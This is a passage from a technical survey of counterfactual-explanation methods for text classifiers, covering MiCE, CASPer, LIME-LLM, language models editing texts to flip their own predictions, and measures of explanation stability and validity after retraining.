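Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, start from Miller's point that an explanation depends on the foil, the alternative outcome it is contrasted with. In their example, the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" has the answer "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" makes it "in the laundry hamper".

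MiCE first trains the language model T5 to fill in blanks in a text, given the text's label. For example, the negative review "The film was boring." becomes the training input "negative: The film was [blank].", and T5 learns to restore "boring". The labels can be the correct ones or the predictions of the model being explained. Using predictions helps someone who has the model but not its labelled data.

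MiCE uses the model being explained to choose which tokens to mask. For each token, it calculates a gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if the numbers representing that token changed slightly. It then masks the tokens with the largest gradients, covering between 20% and 55% of the text during training.

To edit a text, MiCE puts the target label in front, as in "positive: The film was [blank].", and T5 might now fill the blank with "exciting". MiCE uses binary search to choose how much of the text to mask, between 0% and 55%. If editing a given share is enough to change the prediction, it tries a smaller one, and otherwise a larger one. It tests four shares per round and samples 15 fillings for each. If no candidate receives the target label, it edits the three most promising texts further, for up to three rounds.

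Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews (IMDB), newsgroup posts in six classes, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about reading passages. The explained models were versions of RoBERTa, and the target was always the model's second most likely label. The following results are from training with predicted labels.

| Task | Flip rate | Edit size, as a share of the original's words | Fluency ratio |
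|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| newsgroup posts | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

The fluency ratio is a language model's average loss on the edited text divided by its loss on the original, so a value near 1 means the edit left the text about as predictable as before. Training with correct labels raised the flip rate on the reading questions to 94.5% and made little difference elsewhere.

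To test whether the high flip rate comes from training T5 with labels, Ross and colleagues left the label out of one stage or both on the film reviews.

| Label while training | Label while editing | Flip rate | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 99.4% | 36.9% |
| no | yes | 99.7% | 36.2% |
| yes | no | 99.9% | 32.7% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 17.3% |

MiCE nearly always reached the target prediction even without labels, because its search tries many candidates and checks each one against the explained model. With labels, its edits were about half the size. A flip rate near 100% is therefore weak evidence that an editor has learned which words express a label.

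The search also requires a lot of computation. Each round after the first can require generating 180 texts and running the explained model on each. Editing one film review took about 15 seconds on average.

### Edits by MiCE and edits by people

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews. The human edits came from a contrast set, a collection of test examples that experts had changed slightly, in this case to reverse the true label. The comparison included only reviews for which the human edit also changed the explained model's prediction. The human edits changed 14.9% of the words and had a fluency ratio of 1.01, while MiCE's changed 17.9% and had a ratio of 0.949.

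Although the edits were similar in size, MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that people had changed. This is not necessarily a fault, since the people were trying to reverse the meaning and MiCE is designed to reverse a prediction. One review praised a war film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and left the praise unchanged, and the prediction switched from positive to negative.

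Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on ratings in general. They took 902 reviews for which MiCE had found a very small edit and looked for tokens that it removed or inserted more often than their frequency would suggest. When the target was "negative", the most over-represented removals included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was "positive", the most over-represented removal was "4/10". A person asked to make the review negative would probably have rewritten the praise and missed the classifier's reliance on ratings.

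MiCE's edits may still not be minimal. Ross and colleagues concede that the search does not guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary, so a subset of the changes might have been enough. The experiments in *TIGTEC* suggest that smaller edits were often possible. On 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words, MiCE reached the target prediction in 99.6% of cases and changed 18.0% of the words. TIGTEC, which also masks influential words but replaces them one at a time, succeeded in 98.2% of cases and changed 4.2% of the words. TIGTEC had a slight advantage, since it produced three edits per review and the comparison used the one closest in meaning.

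### The label is fixed, the wording is not

MiCE and GYC give the user roughly the opposite kind of control from Polyjuice. A MiCE user can request a "positive" prediction but can't directly choose which words change or whether the edit is a negation, a new adjective or a different rating.

GYC offers more choice because the condition can be something other than sentiment. Any model that scores a text can supply it, without the sentence pairs that Polyjuice needs. But the score only measures whether the condition holds, so a model that detects place names does not penalize changes to the adjectives. Only the proximity term discourages other changes, and its weight by then is 0.02.

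This freedom is partly an advantage for explanation, since a user who had specified the words would never have learned about the ratings. It is a drawback for tests of a particular ability, which should change one thing and keep the rest constant. Ross and colleagues also warn that simply adding MiCE's edits to training data could reinforce faults such as the reliance on ratings.

### CASPer: an encoder replaces the search

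GYC's first step, reproducing the input text, turned out to be fragile. Two of its inventors, Nishtha Madaan and Diptikalyan Saha, reported this with Bedathur in *Robust Text Perturbation using Sequence-to-Sequence Pre-Training* (2021), which presented a successor called CASPer. They found that GYC reproduces only short and simple texts well, and that its success depends on the random text from which the search starts. On Yelp and IMDB reviews, it failed to reproduce 98% of the inputs and so generated no output for them. They left it out of the comparison.

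The researchers had a new method to promote, but the finding is more credible because they were criticising their own work and it fits the earlier results. The Yelp sentences in the GYC experiments had at most 15 words, and the GYC paper already described longer sentences as taking a lot of computation to reproduce. Dependence on the starting text also reduces stability, because the same input may yield an edit on one run and nothing on the next.

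CASPer does without the search for a reproduction. It uses BART, a language model with an encoder, which reads the whole input and turns it into numbers, and a decoder, which writes a text from those numbers. An unaltered BART already returns something close to the input. CASPer then adds a learned adjustment to the decoder's last layer at each position and minimises

−log p(a | y) + Σₜ KL(p̄ₜ ‖ pₜ),

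where a is the target attribute and y the generated text. The first part falls as the attribute becomes more probable. In the second, pₜ is BART's original distribution over the next word and p̄ₜ the adjusted one, and KL measures how far they differ. A fuller account, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, prints a minus sign before the second part. That would reward large departures from the original, contrary to the explanation beside it, so the plus sign in the earlier paper must be right. The adjustment takes about 100 steps for each text.

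The encoder solves the problem of getting started, but CASPer often fails to preserve the input's wording. One input is a question about who "gave this movie an 8.1 rating". A version meant to be positive departs from the input after the 8 and continues, "Asgardian is regarded as one of the best Nordic films ever directed." An output for a disappointed customer's review mentions the tallest woman in the world.

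The scores are consistent with this impression. On IMDB, similarity in meaning to the input was 0.231 for CASPer and 0.317 for Polyjuice, though CASPer had the lowest perplexity of all the methods. Madaan and colleagues also report low word overlap with the input as a sign of diversity, but this measures distance from the original, so a text about an unrelated Nordic film improves the score. Their comparison of methods omits how often the sentiment changed, so it is hard to judge what the loss of content achieved.

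### Explaining one black box with another

GYC, MiCE and CASPer all use a large neural network to explain a neural network. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, object that this replaces one opaque model with two. They distinguish methods by where the change takes place. A transparent method adds, removes or replaces words in the text itself. An opaque method computes

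z = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε),

where g turns the text x into a list of numbers, ε is a small change to that list, and g⁻¹ turns the result z back into words. The space of such lists is called a latent space. A small ε does not guarantee a small change in the wording, as CASPer's outputs illustrate.

Delaunay and colleagues treat transparency as a matter of degree. They count MiCE as partially transparent, because it edits words even though T5 selects them, and GYC as partially opaque, because the user at least states a condition. To test whether the added complexity improves the results, they compared six methods on 100 short texts from each of three tasks. SEDC, the method by Martens and Provost, only masks influential words. Growing Net makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each with a related word from the dictionary WordNet. It then tries two words, then three, and so on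 until the label changes. Growing Language works similarly but takes its replacements from a language model's word representations. The other three were Polyjuice and two fully opaque methods, xSPELLS and cfGAN. For a classifier based on DistilBERT, the six methods changed the label at these rates.

| Method | Fake news | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 56% | 98% |
| Growing Net | 88% | 84% | 90% |
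| Growing Language | 77% | 17% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | 21% | 16% | 29% |
| xSPELLS | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| cfGAN | 9% | 3% | 48% |

Growing Net also stayed close to the originals and took at most 11 seconds per text on average, while xSPELLS changed the texts the most. For "This is one of Polanski's best films", Growing Language replaced "best" with "worst", whereas cfGAN returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". Despite such output, cfGAN had the best plausibility score of the six, which is a reason to distrust the score.

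These results suggest that simple word replacement is often good enough for short texts with two labels. They are weaker evidence against the editors in this section. Delaunay and colleagues did not test GYC, and they excluded MiCE because it needs too much computation. Polyjuice's rates are low because it has no target label, regardless of the space it works in. On spam, the opaque method xSPELLS did best with all three types of classifier.

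Editors that work in a latent space can also make small edits. CLOSS, another editor in the *TIGTEC* comparison, searches the explained model's latent space for candidates and then selects among the resulting word changes. It reached the target for 97.3% of the film reviews and changed only 2.3% of the words, fewer than any other method in the comparison. Its texts were somewhat less predictable to a language model than MiCE's. The selection step may explain the small edits, since it keeps only the replacements that contribute to the new label.

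Fluency is also a reason to use a language model. SEDC turned the Polanski sentence into "This is one of MASK MASK MASK". If a classifier changes its label for such a text, it may be because the input is strange. Ross and colleagues want fluent edits for this reason. Delaunay and colleagues partly agree, concluding that plausible edits need outside knowledge, from either a language model or a resource such as WordNet.

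The objection seems strongest when applied to the choice of edit. A reader can verify that an edit changes the label by running the explained model on both texts, even if the editor is opaque, but can't tell from the two texts why MiCE found this edit instead of another, or whether it just reflects T5's tendency to generate certain words. With the film ratings, the reader can at least follow up by hand by changing only 7/10 to 4/10 in other favourable reviews and seeing how often the prediction changes.

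## Asking a language model for a small edit

MiCE may generate 180 candidate texts in a single round of its search. With a chat model, a user can paste in "The film was boring." and ask for a version that counts as positive. The wording of the request replaces blanks, control codes and gradients. In 2024, Wang and colleagues criticized editors such as GYC and CASPer because users cannot precisely control which words change, and the changes are not necessarily minimal. Those editors write the new text with a language model, as a chat model does, so the same problems may also arise with prompting. But a chat model also accepts instructions about the size and place of an edit, and studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the effects of such instructions.

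### What a prompt can specify

The simplest instruction names the target label. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) compares a prompt that names the new sentiment with one that asks for the opposite of the current sentiment. With Llama 2 70B, the wording made little difference for film reviews but mattered for multiple-choice questions, where several answers differ from the original one and only one matches a named target.

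Instructions about the size of the edit range from vague to exact. Madsen and colleagues asked for "as few edits as possible" and, in a résumé example, for at most five words. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, defined a counterfactual explanation in the prompt, including the condition that the edit be minimal. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, explained the formula they would use to measure the distance.

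A prompt can also contain examples, each pairing an original text with a good edit. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 wrote counterfactuals comparable to people's even when the examples in its prompt were illogical, so the ability seems to come mostly from its original training. Madsen and colleagues used no examples. They argue that an example of a model explaining itself would have to contain a true explanation, which people cannot supply. Testing edits on the model first and keeping those that changed its prediction would partly avoid this problem, but it would not show that a smaller edit was impossible.

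Finally, a user can ask the model to list the words behind its prediction and then to change only those. MiCE also identifies influential words before editing, but it uses gradients rather than the model's own list. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the list for a negative review is "dull, predictable, failed, engage", and the edited review calls the film engaging and enjoyable.

### Predict, edit, predict again

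In these studies, the language model edits a text to explain its own prediction, producing a self-generated counterfactual. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the prediction and the edit, so the model could in principle draw on whatever determines its predictions. Polyjuice has no such connection to the classifier.

The researchers test these edits in three steps:

1. The model predicts a label for the original text.
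2. It edits the text so that its own prediction would become the target label.
3. It predicts a label for the edited text in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains neither the first prediction nor the request for an edit.

In one example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software engineering job. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, it replaced the candidate's bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. It accepted the edited résumé in a new session, so the edit was valid and suggests that the degree mattered.

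Without the fresh context, the model might give the target label only because the earlier conversation mentions it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured validity with and without the fresh context, using seven models and six data sets. Four of their results follow, two in each direction.

| Model | Task | Validity in a fresh context | Validity in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | school maths problems | 0% | 86% |
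| Gemma 2 27B | school maths problems | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes/no decisions, such as granting a loan | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | film reviews | 92% | 54% |

In the maths rows, the models probably repeated the target number they had been given. The other two rows show that the earlier conversation can also lower validity, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct for its effect.

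In one of the maths problems, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and enough gummy worms to double the total, which makes 16 pounds. The researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22 instead of 25; changing it to 3.5 would have worked. When given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered 26. The prompt asked for the final number without any working, so the low validity on maths problems may partly reflect weak mental arithmetic.

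Madsen and colleagues ran the test on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions and an inference task. Llama 2 and Mistral produced consistently valid counterfactuals only on the film reviews, and Falcon did poorly throughout. The study used only texts that the model had classified correctly, because the target was the opposite of the correct label. If a model had already misread a positive review as negative, it could have passed the test without changing the text. The later studies avoid this problem by choosing the target from the model's own prediction. They can also include explanations of mistakes, which users may need most.

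### Distance from the smallest valid edit

An edit can pass the fresh-context test and still be much larger than necessary. Free text has too many possible versions to search for the smallest valid edit, so Mayne and colleagues used small tables and described their rows in words. For example, they might describe a house with 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors, and ask whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Each feature has a fixed list of values, so the researchers could ask a model about all 1,600 possible houses and look up the nearest one with the other label.

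They did the same for 1,920 combinations of age and education, from which the model predicts whether an American earns over $50,000, and for 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, from which it predicts heart disease. The predictions don't have to be correct, because they are testing whether a model can find an edit that changes its own answer.

To measure distance, they used Gower's distance, the average change per feature as a share of that feature's range:

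d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σ |zₖ − zₖ′| / (maxₖ − minₖ), summed over the p features.

Reducing a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet uses 500/9,500 of the range of areas, or about 0.053. Dividing by the four features gives a distance of 0.013. The excess distance of a valid edit is then

excess = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest valid alternative).

If the nearest house with the other label is 0.05 away and the model's edit is 0.35 away, the excess is 0.30.

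Mayne and colleagues gave each model two prompts. The first asked for a revision that would change the model's answer. The second asked for the smallest such revision, one just across the model's decision boundary (the line between inputs with different predictions). This table gives the validity without and with the request for a minimal edit.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
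| Gemma 2 27B | 99% → 50% | 100% → 15% | 100% → 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% → 11% | 92% → 13% | 94% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% → 10% | 78% → 21% | 91% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% → 67% | 100% → 18% | 100% → 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 52% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% |
| o3 | 100% → 50% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 32% |

The average excess distance of the valid edits fell too.

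| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.01 |
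| o3 | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.02 |

When they weren't asked for a small edit, the models often chose extreme values. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors. This edit is almost certain to work, but it does not show which feature mattered or how large a change was needed.

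When models were asked for a small edit, most of their edits were too small to change the prediction. The low excess distances in the second table make the results look better than they are, because they cover only the valid edits. A tiny edit can be valid only if the original is already close to the boundary, so these averages come largely from easy cases. The share of all inputs for which a model found a smallest valid edit is more informative. With the request, this share rose from 2.9% to 14.9% on average but never exceeded 32%, and it fell for both DeepSeek models on the income task.

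Rewording each prompt in twenty ways and raising the sampling temperature (which makes the output more random) hardly changed the pattern. It also held for three other distance measures. The paper says this last check used the house data, but the figures for Gower's distance match the income results, so the check probably used the income data.

Wang and colleagues' complaint therefore needs some refining for prompted models. Asking for a small edit does make edits smaller, so the user has some control over size. But the models don't reliably predict how large a change is needed, and asking for the smallest valid edit usually produces an invalid one.

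### Larger models and decisive words

Kalyvas and colleagues ran the test on ordinary text, using ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The tasks were film reviews and natural language inference, and every prompt asked for minimal changes. The flip rates with the basic prompt were as follows.

| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
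| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher, but the gains were uneven. Qwen improved little from 32 to 72 billion parameters, as did Llama from 8 to 70 billion on film reviews.

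Asking the model for the decisive words before the edit gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 settings. In Kalyvas and colleagues' table, this prompt has a higher flip rate than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 settings and a slightly higher average (63% against 62%), although they write that it lowers the flip rate. It did lower the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Another prompt, which kept the model's first prediction in the conversation while it wrote the edit, had the highest flip rate in 12 settings.

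They also measured the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. Asking for the decisive words first usually raised this share, and larger models scored higher, but even the largest averaged only about 50% to 59%. An edit outside the marked words can still be a good explanation. When MiCE changed 7/10 to 4/10 and left the praise unchanged, the edit showed what the classifier relied on, but it would have scored poorly on this measure if the annotators had marked only the praise.

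Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that asking the model to identify the decisive words before writing the counterfactual lowered validity in 30 of 42 model and data set combinations. But that prompt also asked for minimal changes, and their basic prompt did not, so the request for small edits may have caused the drop, as in the tables above. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes whether or not they asked for the decisive words first, so theirs is the better comparison.

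Mistral Small's apparent success on the maths problems is doubtful. Its score rose from 0% to 74% when it listed the decisive words first, but its validity in the same conversation fell to 1%. At a higher temperature, the two figures are 1% and 67%, which suggests that the columns were swapped.

### Whether scale or reasoning helps

In the results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, larger models tend to produce valid edits more often than smaller ones, although they write the opposite. With the basic prompt at temperature zero, the larger of two related models leads in 12 of 18 comparisons, the smaller leads in 5, and one is a tie. The larger Llama model leads on all six data sets, which agrees with Kalyvas and colleagues, but the other two model families are less consistent.

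Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. This is consistent with the other results, because their smallest model had 27 billion parameters and most of the improvement in the Qwen family came below that size. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Replacing "boring" with "exciting" will change almost any competent model's label, whereas finding the smallest sufficient edit to a description of a house requires a rough estimate of where the model's own answers change.

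Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 70B produced valid minimal edits more often than Llama 3.3 70B on the house data (21% against 10%) but less often on the income data (10% against 15%). The best result on house prices was o3's 40%, and the best on income was 67%, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 without its reasoning mode. Kalyvas and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The newest model in any of the three studies is o3, from April 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models would do.

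All three studies show that a model's claim to have changed its own prediction needs checking, and that validity varies greatly with the task. A high validity rate on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of high validity on harder tasks.

### Fixing the words in advance

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains a separate classifier by having a language model fill only specified gaps in a text, which leaves the language model less to decide. It builds on LIME, an older method that deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's predictions and fits a simple formula in which each word has a weight. The deletions leave fragments such as "movie bad", on which the classifier's predictions may be unreliable.

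LIME-LLM replaces words instead of deleting them. For each new text, a program draws a mask, which is a list with a 1 or 0 for each word. The language model has to copy every word marked 1 exactly and write something new for every word marked 0. For "The film was boring.", the mask 1, 1, 1, 0 means the model can change only the word "boring".

The prompt also specifies that half of the new texts should keep the original label and half should receive a different one. For texts that should change label, it rules out synonyms for important words, because language models otherwise tend to replace "terrible" with "poor", which reads well but doesn't change the label.

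Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 such texts for each input in a single call. The classifier labels them, and LIME-LLM finds the word weights w that minimise

Σ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + Ω(w),

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's score for the i-th new text, zᵢ its mask, and πᵢ a number that gives texts close to the original more influence. Ω(w) penalises complicated solutions. An edit that fails to change the label is still useful here, since it shows that the masked words were not enough to change the prediction with that replacement.

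Mihaila and colleagues compared the weights with words that people had marked as important in 150 texts. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, which also removes words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
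| LLiMe, which paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The most relevant comparison for LIME-LLM is LLiMe, which also uses a language model but doesn't restrict which words the model may change. A free paraphrase can alter vocabulary, tone and grammar at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the prediction. LLiMe also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the toxic texts, probably because safety filters blocked its paraphrases.

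The paper's largest claimed gain, 135% over LIME on grammatical errors, is less convincing. LIME scored 0.255, much worse than guessing, which suggests that its weights pointed in the wrong direction. The gain over SHAP is about 10%.

These scores measure agreement with people, not how often the language model followed the mask or reached the requested label. A program can easily check whether the model followed the mask by comparing the words marked 1 before and after the edit. To check an instruction such as "change only the decisive words", it would first have to determine which words are decisive. The mask therefore gives the user reliable control over where the edit is made, provided that the program rejects texts that break it. The mask alone does not identify a good place to edit or guarantee a valid edit.

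### Poor self-knowledge or poor editing

A self-generated counterfactual may fail because the model wrongly predicted how it would label the new text, or because it predicted correctly but did not produce the intended text. In the example about the sweets, a model could correctly predict that it would answer 25 to some problem and still be unable to write that problem.

A success is also ambiguous, because a model could pass without any knowledge of itself. Madsen and colleagues note that it could reproduce human behaviour in both steps, replacing "boring" with "exciting" and then labelling the new review "positive" because people would do the same.

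Mayne and colleagues removed much of the difficulty of writing by having the model only choose values from a list. They also tested other explanations for the failures, including whether the models could measure distance. For this, they asked which of four houses was closest to a given one. The reasoning models were right in at least 98% of trials and the others in 58% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the weaker models' failures, but not those of o3, which made no mistakes on this test.

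Chance variation between prompts explains few of the failures. To test whether the model's answers were too erratic to have a decision boundary, the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every rewording.

This leaves poor self-knowledge as the main remaining explanation. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning traces on the house data, and the model did not explicitly predict its own answer in any of them. It relied on general statements, such as that more bathrooms usually raise the price. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions they read were often wrong. They did not measure how often, and a written trace may not reflect everything that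 determines the answer, so the evidence for poor self-knowledge is only suggestive.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers would write the candidates themselves, for instance "The film was exciting.", "The film was barely boring." and "The movie was boring.", and ask the model which of them it would label positive. They would then have it label each text in a fresh context. Because the model would not have to write anything, mistakes would show poor self-knowledge. The researchers should also ask a second model to predict the first one's labels. If the second model did equally well, the first could have succeeded without any special knowledge of itself.

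In the reverse experiment, a program would run each edited text in a fresh context and give the model the resulting label before its next attempt. If the model then found small valid edits, its earlier failures would have come from lacking these labels. If it still failed, it would be poor at editing or searching. Mayne and colleagues' tables could be used for both experiments because they already contain each model's answer to every possible input.

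The result would also show which remedy to try. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior badly because standard training never rewards them for predicting it well. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which additional training improved a model's knowledge of itself, and suggest that such training might also improve its explanations. For a user who only needs a valid edit, automatic feedback after each attempt would probably be simpler.

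## What stability means and how it is measured

A counterfactual explanation can be unstable because of the editor that produces it or the model it explains. A chat model asked twice to make "The film was boring." positive may return "The film was exciting." one day and "The film kept me awake." the next. Even if the editor returns the same edit every time, that edit may stop changing the label after the developers retrain the classifier.

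For stability, Wang and colleagues cite only two ways of constructing test examples, contrast sets and *Break, Perturb, Build*. In the wider literature, "stability" has at least four meanings.

| What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| the input, slightly | the counterfactual text |
| the random draw or the wording of the prompt | the counterfactual text |
| the explained model, through retraining | the label of the counterfactual text |
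| the probabilities from which a model samples | the sampled word, unless another word has gained on it |

The terminology also varies. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses "stability" for changes to the input and "robustness" for changes to the model. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) uses "robustness" for both.

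### Similar inputs, similar counterfactuals

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure how far the counterfactual moves when the input changes a little:

instability = E[d(c, c̃)], with x̃ drawn from p(x).

Here p(x) is a random process that turns the original x into a slightly altered version x̃. The editor's counterfactuals for x and x̃ are c and c̃, and E is the average over many altered versions. Lower values are better.

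Suppose an editor changes "The film was boring." to "The film was exciting." It then changes three similar sentences: "The film was dull." to "The film was exciting.", "The film was very boring." to "The film was very exciting.", and "The film was tedious." to "The film kept me awake." These three counterfactuals are 0, 1 and 3 words away from the first one, so the instability is the average, about 1.33 words.

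Artelt and colleagues worked with numerical data, where they could add random noise to every feature. For a linear classifier, they calculated the instability exactly. The closest counterfactual lies directly across the boundary from the input, so it moves by the same amount as the input when the input shifts parallel to the boundary, and stays where it is when the input shifts towards the boundary. With d features and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the counterfactual's average squared movement is therefore d − 1.

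They call this a "curse of dimensionality" because instability grows with the number of features, d. But most of that growth comes from adding more noise, which also moves the input by an average squared distance of d. With 100 features, the average squared distance is 100 for the input and 99 for the counterfactual, so the counterfactual is slightly steadier than the input.

They also compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which must lie where real examples of the target class are common. Below are the median distances between the original input's counterfactual and the altered input's, for one of three classifiers.

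| Data set | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| wine | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| breast cancer | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| handwritten digits | 53.71 | 48.78 |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable with all three classifiers on all three data sets. Instability fell by 74% to 83% on the wine data set but by only 4% to 14% on the other two.

A useless editor can easily get a low instability score. An editor that replaces every negative review with "The film was exciting." has an instability of zero, even if the review was about the acting. Researchers therefore need to report the score with a measure of how close the edited text is to the original.

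Perfect neighbour stability may also be unattainable. Jiang and colleagues cite Leofante and Potyka's result that a method returning a single counterfactual cannot in general keep the distance between counterfactuals within a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. For example, suppose a classifier on the number line returns "negative" between −1 and 1 and "positive" elsewhere. The closest counterfactual for 0.01 is 1, while for −0.01 it is −1. The inputs are 0.02 apart and the counterfactuals are 2 apart, a ratio of 100. Moving the inputs closer to zero increases this ratio without limit.

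In the review "The film was boring.", replacing one word, either "film" or "boring", is enough to change the label. A slight change to the review could change which of these two counterfactuals is returned. Leofante and Potyka address this by returning several different counterfactuals, so that the sets for two similar inputs contain similar members even if their order changes.

Artelt and colleagues regard instability as a form of unfairness. For example, two loan applicants with nearly the same finances might be told to raise their incomes by very different amounts. Jiang and colleagues add that similar counterfactuals may still require different amounts of effort, since a change of the same size may be harder in one feature than in another.

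### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

To test whether an editor gives consistent results, one can run it several times on the same input and explained model, then average the distance over all pairs of results. This is the formula for diversity from the first section, except that lower values are better here. GYC would often score poorly on this test because its search depends on its random starting text.

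A chat model set to choose the most probable token each time should give nearly identical answers to identical prompts. Repeating a prompt is therefore a weak test of how firmly the input determines the edit, and rewording it is a harder one. Mayne and colleagues reworded their prompts but compared only validity and edit size, which could stay the same even if every rewording produced a different edit.

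The explained model has to stay fixed because variation in the model can be mistaken for variation in the editor. Sokol and colleagues criticise measures of explanation uncertainty for mixing variation in the model with variation in the explainer, since they often compare explanations across differently initialised models or with parts of a network switched off at random. Separating the two is particularly hard for self-generated counterfactuals, where one language model both makes the prediction and edits the text. A researcher could at least make the predictions deterministic and let only the editing vary.

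### Validity after retraining

Companies retrain classifiers when new data arrive. A counterfactual that worked before may then stop working, which matters most to someone who has acted on it. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measure this with the invalidation rate:

IV(c) = E[I(f′(c) ≠ f(c))],

where f is the original model, f′ a retrained one, and I equals 1 when the two give the counterfactual c different labels. If 30 of 100 retrained models disagree with the original, the rate is 0.30. Other papers report the share that survives, under the name "validity after retraining".

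Black and colleagues used six tabular datasets, not text. They trained a neural network on each and computed counterfactuals for it. They also trained 100 networks with one random example missing from the training data, and another 100 with a different random seed, which changes the starting values of the parameters. The table gives results for the closest counterfactuals by straight-line distance, before and after a correction called Stable Neighbor Search.

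| Data set | Invalidated, one example missing | Invalidated, new seed | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% → 0% | 56% → 6% | 4.49 → 6.23 |
| seizures | 64% → 2% | 77% → 13% | 8.23 → 9.60 |
| heart monitoring of fetuses | 48% → 0% | 49% → 0% | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| warfarin doses | 35% → 0% | 30% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| home equity loans | 55% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 0.11 → 1.71 |
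| Taiwanese credit | 27% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 2.65 → 4.68 |

Another search method reached 94% on the seizure data. These rates are high considering how little changed between the networks.

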